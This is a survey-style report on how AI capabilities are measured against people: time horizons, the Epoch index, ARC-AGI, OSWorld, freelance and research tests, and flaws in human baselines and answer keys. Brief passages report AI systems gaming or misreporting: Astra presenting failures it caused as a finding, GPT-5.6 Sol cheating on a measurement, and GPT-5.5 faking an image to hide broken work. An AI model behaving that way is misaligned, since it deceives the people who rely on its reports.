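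METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI programming tools, excludes models above that limit when fitting the trend, a rule it attributes to METR. This is sensible, but it leaves the strongest models out of the estimate of how fast AI is improving. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data in October, the newest model on the chart was still Mythos, which METR had added in May. METR's series therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in the second half of 2026.

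### The 50% bar and the focus on software

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the 50% bar. Someone who failed at half of their assignments would not keep most jobs, so a 50% horizon can overstate what AI can do at work. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The two horizons grew at almost the same rate, however, doubling every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 days at 50%. The fivefold gap between them is a little over two doublings, so at that pace the 80% horizon would reach a given length about 16 months after the 50% horizon did. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also stresses this gap, but finds the trend clear enough to suggest that METR is measuring something real.

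Marcus's objection is stronger for work that needs very high reliability. In the imaginary example above, the 50% horizon is two hours, but the same curve would put the 99% horizon at just over a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It expects the trend at 99% to look similar, but it has not shown this. The 50% horizon is most useful where someone can easily check the work and try again.

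METR's focus on software is harder to address by changing the success threshold. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Such tasks suit AI training, as games and formal proofs do, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones.

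Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people small and biased. METR's own comparison of human workers supports part of this criticism. On a few of METR's real internal software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. AI performance matched the contractors' times more closely, so METR advises interpreting a time horizon as the time a newcomer would need. This changes which people AI has caught up with, but it would change the growth rate only if the gap between newcomers and experts varied with task length.

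METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other domains, but the horizons themselves differed greatly. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The measure may not work at all in some domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of video understanding and another of a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which human time predicted AI success poorly. On such tasks, two systems could perform almost equally well but have very different horizons. Romero and colleagues credit METR with using a human unit but deny that it provides a single scale for all cognitive tasks.

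### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI covers more kinds of task because it doesn't require data on how long they take people. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because benchmarks saturate quickly and different models have often been tested on different ones. They solved both problems by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

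Their formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a model has a capability of 2 and both benchmarks have a slope of 2, it should score about 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and about 12% on one of difficulty 3.

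A computer estimates these values from the benchmark scores. It starts with the same guess for every model and benchmark, then adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. An early model and a recent one that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores because they link too few benchmarks.

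The units have no absolute meaning because many different sets of numbers fit the scores equally well. Adding 100 to the capability and both difficulties in the example leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Multiplying them all by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale, which they did by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on that scale and about 126 on the ECI, which uses a different scale. A model at 150 on the ECI is therefore not 20% more capable than a model at 125, and no score marks human level.

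Differences between ECI scores can still show whether progress has changed pace, and they show a clear acceleration in 2024 but little sign of another since. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the leading score at 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The score rose by about 16 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21. Epoch estimates that it grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, around 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra averaged about 16 points a year.

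A single score also hides differences between models. Across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that combined text with images. They also think the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably overestimated, because few models have yet done well on them. Errors in the benchmarks also affect the index.

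### Do the two measures agree?

The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024 while time horizons have grown exponentially, but both can reflect the same progress. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that each fixed gain in score corresponded to multiplying the horizon by a constant factor. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on the study's original scale, which corresponds to multiplying the horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubling it about every four months. This is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

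Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Part of that match, like Krakauer's correlations among benchmarks, reflects newer models doing better on everything. The agreement about timing is more informative, because both measures show faster progress since 2024 and Epoch's method doesn't use METR's human timings. Errors in those timings therefore can't explain the acceleration in the ECI.

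Neither measure shows how fast AI is catching up with people across most cognitive domains. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, but it mostly tests software work. The ECI covers more subjects but has no human baseline. Both measures could keep rising quickly even if models improved only on the tasks they already do well.

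## Where do AI systems still fall short of people?

On the latest scores available in November 2026, people still did better than AI systems at reading clocks, doing household tasks, completing most paid freelance projects and carrying out open-ended research. AI had caught up within the past year in routine computer use and in learning the rules of unfamiliar games.

### Clocks and household robots

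Reading an analogue clock is the simplest task on that list. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, reports that on a test called ClockBench, the best model read 50.1% of the clocks correctly, while people read 90.1%. The survey contrasts this with the gold-medal score that Google's Gemini earned at the mathematical olympiad, a result far beyond most people. The survey's results run to about March 2026, so the clock score doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

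According to the same survey, robots succeed at 12% of household tasks, while a healthy adult would probably manage nearly all of them. Robots do much better in software simulations, which are more predictable than homes, and have reached 89.4% on a simulated test of handling objects. In the physical world, AI can drive reliably under the right conditions. Waymo's driverless cars made about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, but Stanford HAI notes that such services run mostly in good weather, with people off-site who can take over.

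Two newer results suggest robotics is advancing quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026 on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, scored 27.6%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Neither result updates the 12% figure, because simulations and factory lines have less variety than kitchens.

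### Using a computer

OSWorld tests AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, on tasks in real desktop and web programs. The project's own summary, *OSWorld*, reports that people completed about 72.4% of the tasks, while the best model at the test's launch in 2024 completed 12.2%. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 72.7%. That lead over people is too small to mean much, but it had grown by August, when Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, showed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a specialised agent at 90.2%. The human score comes from the test's original release, so the size of the lead is approximate.

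The test's creators have since built a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, it has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The paper that introduced the new version, *OSWorld2.0*, reports that one Claude model averaged 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 in the original. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a much higher score of 72.6% on the same test. This is probably a partial score, the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passes, whereas the 20.6% counts only tasks completed in full. An agent that passed nine of ten equal checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 90% and a full-completion score of zero. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) already gives GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, a partial score of 46.7%.

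The difference between full completion and partial scores matters most in long tasks, where small error rates compound. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it will complete a task with 20 checkpoints only 36% of the time. Full completion is the more useful measure for an employer who needs the whole job done, while partial scores are better for tracking progress between models.

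### Learning new rules: the ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns a rule it hasn't seen, rather than skills it could have picked up in training. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The second grid in each pair comes from applying a rule to the first, such as filling every closed shape with one colour. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the tests, describes the aim as making puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI".

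Version 2 appeared in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. Its designers tested the puzzles on people and used only those that at least two participants had solved in the scoring sets. Some people can therefore solve each scored puzzle, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on version 1 of the ARC-AGI puzzles but 3.0% on version 2. An entry from the 2024 prize contest fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. The paper treats scores below 5% as noise. Drops this large suggest that the systems had learned to solve the first set of puzzles without gaining much general ability to infer rules. AI systems no longer fall short on version 1, where ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The version 2 scores date from May 2025, so they don't show what current models can do.

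Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that developers can gradually fit their training data to a fixed set of puzzles, even a carefully built one. The games come without instructions, so a player has to try actions, observe the effects, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. It paid each person $115 to attempt about nine games in a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. People could solve every game, though not every participant solved every one. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is probably harder to beat than a typical person's performance.

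The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% at the benchmark's launch and had risen to 30.2% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different set-ups on the same set of games.

In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long. The table shows Astra's results in each set-up at four of its six reasoning levels.

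| Reasoning setting | Standard set-up | OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting with OpenAI's tools than at its highest setting without them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses this result, which suggests that Astra could work out the games but lost track of what it had learned when it had to rely on its own notes. OpenAI had made a similar case in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it kept its reasoning. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that argument, but the foundation ran the September tests itself.

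The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard set-up. That made the newer model's advantage look much larger than it was. For a comparison with people, 99.9% is arguably fairer, since people don't forget their reasoning between moves. But the lower score shows that Astra is worse at choosing what to remember than at solving the game. ARC Prize defines AGI as AI that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and believes that a future AGI should be able to pass in the standard set-up.

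Astra also learned from less experience than people did. With OpenAI's tools and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. But Astra was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, enough to pay people for roughly 1,470 attempts at a game before bonuses.

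ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. People and AI may also reach their answers in different ways. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study by LeGris and colleagues in which the puzzles that were hard for people were not generally the ones that were hard for AI. A system can therefore score higher than the average person overall and still fail puzzles that most people find easy.

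### Paid projects and research

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that clients have paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. Scale AI, which created the test with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

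When the test came out in late 2025, the best system automated 2.5% of the projects (six). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% (about 38 projects) for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months later. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, a difference of about one project. The rise isn't due only to better models, because the newer ones also had a stronger set-up, including a second AI agent that criticised their drafts.

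Professionals would not score 100% on this test either, because a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes produce worse work than the first. The index doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, few of the AI's failures were close calls that depended on taste. The center published three Fable 5 samples (a ring design, an advertisement and a set of architectural drawings) and judged that a client would reject all of them.

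High scores would not prove that AI could replace freelancers entirely. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects come with clear briefs and need little outside context. Much of a real job is finding out what the client wants.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on less tidy work that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards by which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Every output would still have needed revision or been rejected. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the employee standard.

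The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and worst on work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to establish how often AI research fails, but as in Epoch's findings, the agents executed the work competently and judged the value of their results poorly.

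### What the remaining gaps have in common

The length of a task doesn't explain all of these failures. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as the time a professional needed rose, so the time-horizon method doesn't work there. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music as an example of work that is quick for a skilled person but that AI still fails at. Current models can take minutes to finish some coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

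AI systems' failure to notice poor work better explains many of the gaps. The center built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while human judges passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge could catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model. An AI system that can't inspect its own work this way will not detect when that work needs fixing.

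*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a milder version of the problem in one of the newest models. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked the model to recreate a famously difficult literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was childish. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but noticed none of them itself. This is one person's trial, and Mollick admits he couldn't always tell whether a flaw came from the AI or from a vague instruction. If he is right, simple errors are no longer the main gap between AI and people.

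This weakness is harder to train away on tasks without a clear score. Software can check a model's proofs thousands of times a day, but nobody has an equally fast and reliable way to check whether a research question is worth asking. Feedback is also scarce for home robots, because practice in real homes is slow and every home is different.

Lasting learning is a separate problem that these tests barely measure. An employee gets better at a job over months, whereas each project or game here is self-contained. Both models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored got zero for long-term storage of new information, and Astra's trouble with its own notes shows that memory can limit a much newer model even within one game. AI could therefore be further behind people in long-running jobs than its scores on single projects suggest.

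### Missing abilities or a shrinking list?

Some of these gaps closed within two years of researchers first measuring them, while others remain open.

| Test | Human reference | Best AI score | Has the gap closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 72.4% | 90.2% (August 2026) | Yes, in about two years |
| ARC-AGI version 3 | People can solve every game | 99.9% with OpenAI's tools, 62.7% without (September 2026) | With the tools, in six months |
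| ClockBench | 90.1% | 50.1% (early 2026) | Not by then |
| Household tasks | No score given, probably near 100% | 12% (early 2026) | Not by then |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | About 1.6 hours per task | 20.6% (mid-2026) | Not by then |
| Remote Labor Index | Work of a paid professional | 15.8% (mid-2026) | No |
| Epoch staff tasks | 100% is the employee standard | 65% (October 2026) | No |

Two of the seven gaps had closed, one of them only with OpenAI's tools. ARC-AGI version 1 is a third closed gap, but it took about seven years to close. The open gaps are not yet strong evidence of lasting limits, because several of the tests are at most a little over a year old.

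People who think AI lacks some basic ability can point to how far scores drop when a harder test replaces an old one. The best scores began at about 3% on ARC-AGI version 2, 0.5% on version 3 and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. On this view, a person who had really learned to use a computer or infer rules would not do so much worse on harder tasks, so each AI success is narrower than it looks and new tests will keep exposing the same weakness.

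The opposing view is that the list of gaps keeps shrinking. Scores on Version 3 rose from almost zero to 62.7% in six months, even without OpenAI's tools, and the share of freelance projects that AI could automate rose sixfold in less than eight months. Starting scores are also low partly because researchers look for tasks that AI fails at and drop those it can do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its staff tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. A list compiled this way will contain failures as long as AI has any, even if they become rarer.

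The second view fits the evidence better for computer use and rule-based games, where successive models have improved quickly on tasks with definite answers. The first view remains plausible for judging one's own work and learning on the job. A model that met Epoch's employee standard without step-by-step correction, or that kept improving over months in the same job, would be strong evidence against the first view.

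## How far can comparisons with human baselines be trusted?

A human baseline records how particular people performed under particular conditions, and an AI system that falls short of it may beat it if either changes. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that attempted that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Under the contestants' rules, which allowed ten hours for the contest and 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

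### What a fair comparison needs

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same questions, instructions, answer format and tools. The people tested would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

Time limits can also lower human scores. Stanford HAI cites a test of understanding long documents on which the best model scored 57.7% and human experts 53.7%, but the experts had only 15 minutes. With an hour, they might well have outscored the model. People who gain nothing from a right answer may also give up early, which makes the human baseline too low.

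Researchers also have to choose whether to compare AI with the average person in their sample or the best. In 2024 OpenAI described its o1 model as competitive with human experts on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, because it scored 78.2%. By February 2026 the leading model had reached 88.2%, but Stanford HAI still placed it just below the human baseline because it used the best expert's score, 88.6%.

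Many published baselines don't meet these standards. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of them in *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency*. According to Romero and colleagues, such reviews have found that samples were small or chosen for convenience, that people and models sometimes answered different sets of questions, and that researchers didn't report the uncertainty in their results. Small samples can make a comparison inconclusive. If ten people average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 81%, so a model that scores 78% hasn't clearly beaten them.

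Better reporting would at least let readers spot these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the full standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details were missing from all of them.

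### Four expert scores for one science test

GPQA shows how much a baseline can vary even on a carefully made test. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions. Other people who had a PhD in the question's field, or were studying for one, then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside the field. Guessing among the four options would give a score of 25%, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders scored 34%, even with web access and an average of over 30 minutes per question.

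GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that most outsiders got wrong. Writers quote at least four different scores for the experts.

| Expert score | Who took the test | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Experts who checked the questions | All those collected |
| 74% | The same experts, not counting mistakes they later recognised | All those collected |
| 81.2% | Experts who checked the questions | Diamond |
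| Just under 70% | PhD holders whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond |

The first two figures differ because the experts disagreed with the answer key 35% of the time but recognised their own mistake in a quarter of those cases. Adding that quarter, about 9 percentage points, to 65% gives about 74%. The other disagreements could come from faulty questions or from mistakes the experts didn't notice.

The 81.2% score overstates the experts' ability. A question entered Diamond only if both experts had answered it correctly, or if one had and the other had made a clear mistake. The test's creators therefore chose the questions partly because these experts had done well on them. OpenAI's recruits had no part in that selection, so their score is probably a better guide. It comes from a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. However, OpenAI's announcement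 doesn't give the number of experts or the time they had.

Which model first surpassed human experts on GPQA Diamond depends on the baseline. OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% in September 2024, which was higher than the experts OpenAI recruited but lower than the other expert baseline of 81.2%. OpenAI therefore named o1 as the first model to surpass experts, while Stanford HAI names o3, which scored 87.7% a few months later.

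For current models, the choice of expert score no longer changes who scores higher. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about 191 of the 198 questions, which is above all four expert scores. However, the page overstates Astra's lead because it presents the experts' 65% as their score on Diamond. That figure gives a lead of 31 points, compared with 15 using the 81.2%.

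"Above human level" here means that Astra picks the listed answer more often than specialists do in their own field. It also does so in three sciences, whereas each expert answered questions in only one. But the test doesn't involve designing an experiment or noticing that a result looks wrong. OpenAI made a similar point about o1, saying it was better than a PhD holder at some problems a PhD holder would be expected to solve, but not more capable in all respects.

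Small differences near the top of the scale mean very little. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the three leading models are within 0.75 points of each other, or about one and a half questions, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it is saturated. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may also be errors in the answer key. Experts can agree on a wrong answer, so even Diamond's selection process doesn't guarantee that every question is sound. Once a model has answered all the sound questions correctly, it can gain more points only by matching the question writers' mistakes.

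### A test too broad for any one person

Humanity's Last Exam covers so many subjects that no individual could provide a useful baseline for the whole test. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors published it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) because leading models had passed 90% on older academic tests. It has 2,500 public questions in dozens of subjects, and someone who could translate an ancient inscription would probably have to guess at the chemistry questions. At half an hour each, the public questions would also take one person 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks.

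The natural human baseline is a panel of specialists who each answer questions in their own subject. A model that scores 50% might do far better than any of those specialists would alone, but still much worse than the panel as a whole.

The exam's creators also tested candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, so the low initial scores don't measure how far AI was behind people. The later improvement is more informative. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year, before the 2026 models came out.

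### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

A model may score well on a public test because its training data included the questions and answers. This inflates its score without making it better at new problems. Humanity's Last Exam has a separate set of private questions for this reason. A model that had memorised the public ones should do noticeably worse on the private ones.

Faulty answer keys usually have the opposite effect and lower models' scores. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examines a benchmark of 500 real software problems, where automatic tests check whether a model's code works. OpenAI selected 138 problems that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected working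 code.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84%. A model that scores higher might have memorised the answers the faulty tests require, since skill alone would not reliably produce those wrong answers. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. If those tasks were impossible to pass, the highest score a model could legitimately earn would be about 70%.

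The audit of SWE-bench Verified can't show the net effect of the errors on scores, because it covered only problems that o3 had trouble with. This was a good way to find tests that reject correct code, but it would miss many tests that accept bad code, which raise scores.

A faulty answer key distorts the comparison less when people and models both take the test, because both lose points on the same questions. The distortion is greater when researchers don't test people and instead assume that a competent person would score 100%. A model that scores 80% then seems to be 20 points below human level, even though some or all of that gap comes from errors in the key.

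### Performance and competence

A score can mislead even when the questions are new and the answer key is correct. The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), distinguishes what a system does on a test (its performance) from what it can do (its competence). A child who understands addition may get a sum wrong because she can't read the question. A machine may also fail because of how researchers set up the test, or succeed by using a shortcut that wouldn't work elsewhere. Firestone therefore recommends that researchers put people and machines under similar constraints before drawing conclusions about their abilities.

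Language models may have used shortcuts to succeed on early tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Romero and colleagues cite one study that found nearly human results and a later one that found the apparent ability to be brittle. Planning puzzles give a more measurable example. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 block-stacking problems in their ordinary wording but only 12 when researchers scrambled the descriptions to hide the structure. LAMA, a conventional planning program, solved 28 both times.

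GPT-5 evidently relied on familiar wording for part of its success, but people would probably also do worse if someone replaced "put the red block on the blue one" with meaningless terms. GPT-5's drop in performance is evidence of a weakness specific to AI only if it is larger than the drop in people, and researchers can check this only by giving people both versions.

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same ARC-AGI games show the opposite error, in which a restrictive set-up hides an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is harder to classify because the model cheated. Critics of AI tend to look for shortcuts behind its successes, and enthusiasts for bad set-ups behind its failures. Both checks are reasonable, but a fair comparison requires applying them to people too.

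### Checking scores against real work

High scores may be a poor guide to whether a model helps people do their jobs. In an early 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

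The result gave reason to distrust both benchmark scores and users' impressions, but it applied to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published revised estimates in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

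Neither revised estimate rules out zero benefit. METR thought both estimates probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks. The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to later tools, though the trials don't show how large the speedup has become. The trials also compare a person using AI with the same person working without it, so they can't show whether AI could replace that person.

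Scores on abstract puzzles may be a worse guide to usefulness than scores on programming tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles with votes from a site where users choose the better of two answers. The models that did best on the puzzles weren't always the ones users preferred. But users can prefer a wrong answer that reads well, so the mismatch isn't entirely due to the puzzles.

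### Measuring difficulty against the world's population

Romero and colleagues propose a scale on which a question's difficulty is −log(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that could answer it. They rate questions with ADeLe, a method that lists 18 demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model follows written guidelines to rate each question on each demand, from 0 to 5 or more. Romero and colleagues then link these ratings to *p*.

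One of their examples comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Pupils have to calculate the walking speed of a man whose steps are 0.80 metres long, using the formula *n*/*P* = 140, where *n* is his steps per minute and *P* is his step length in metres. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he covers 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour.

Only 19% of the pupils solved this problem. If the same share of the world's population could solve it, its difficulty would be −log₁₀(0.19), or about 0.72. The true share is probably lower, because many adults have forgotten their algebra and young children haven't learned any. At 10% the difficulty would be 1, and at 5% it would be about 1.3.

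The ADeLe ratings need converting because a step up the scale rules out a larger share of people for some abilities than for others. Romero and colleagues estimated that each step divides the number of people who can answer by about 5.1 for knowledge but only 1.6 for comprehension. Five steps up from a question that everyone can answer, about one person in 3,400 could answer a knowledge question and about one in ten a comprehension question. A system rated 5 on both would look equally good at both, but far fewer people could match its knowledge than its comprehension.

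After this adjustment, Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. That would help explain why models do well on GPQA but struggle with less academic work. However, the paper doesn't include the AI scores behind this conclusion, so readers can't tell how large the difference is.

Language models supply the estimates of *p*. Romero and colleagues tested the models by giving them one group's results, such as a single country's, and asking them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning questions, the estimates were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points from assuming that everyone had scored the same as the group.

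The estimates were little or no help on TIMSS, a school mathematics and science test. Their average error was 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the simple assumption. The correlation between estimated and actual results was 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States and England. It was 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, no better than guessing which questions were harder.

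Even the ICAR check is much easier than the method's actual task of estimating how the whole world would perform, because most people in ICAR's main sample were students and about three quarters lived in the United States. Errors of a few percentage points also matter more for hard questions. If one person in 1,000 can answer a question, its difficulty is 3, but an estimate 3 percentage points too high would put it at about 1.5. The scale is therefore least reliable for the rare abilities that would show whether AI has surpassed the best people.

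Using the whole world's population as the reference also lowers the human baseline. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so a system could exceed the average person on this scale and still do worse than a typical healthy, educated adult.

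## Will AI progress continue, and when do forecasters expect it to pass people broadly?

AI scores have risen steadily enough that forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when AI will pass people. The estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions that the scores measure general ability, that the inputs to AI development will keep growing, and that those inputs will keep producing similar gains.

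The assumption about general ability is doubtful. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think progress could speed up in software, games and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and stay slow in messier work. METR's time horizons and much of the ECI are based on easily checked tasks. Extending these trends is therefore a reasonable way to forecast AI's coding ability, but it is weak evidence about when AI could run a research project.

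### Computing, algorithms and their limits

Developers improve models mainly by training them with more computing power and finding more efficient algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though there is little data on models released after 2024. With better algorithms, the computing needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, partly because some include the later stages of training.

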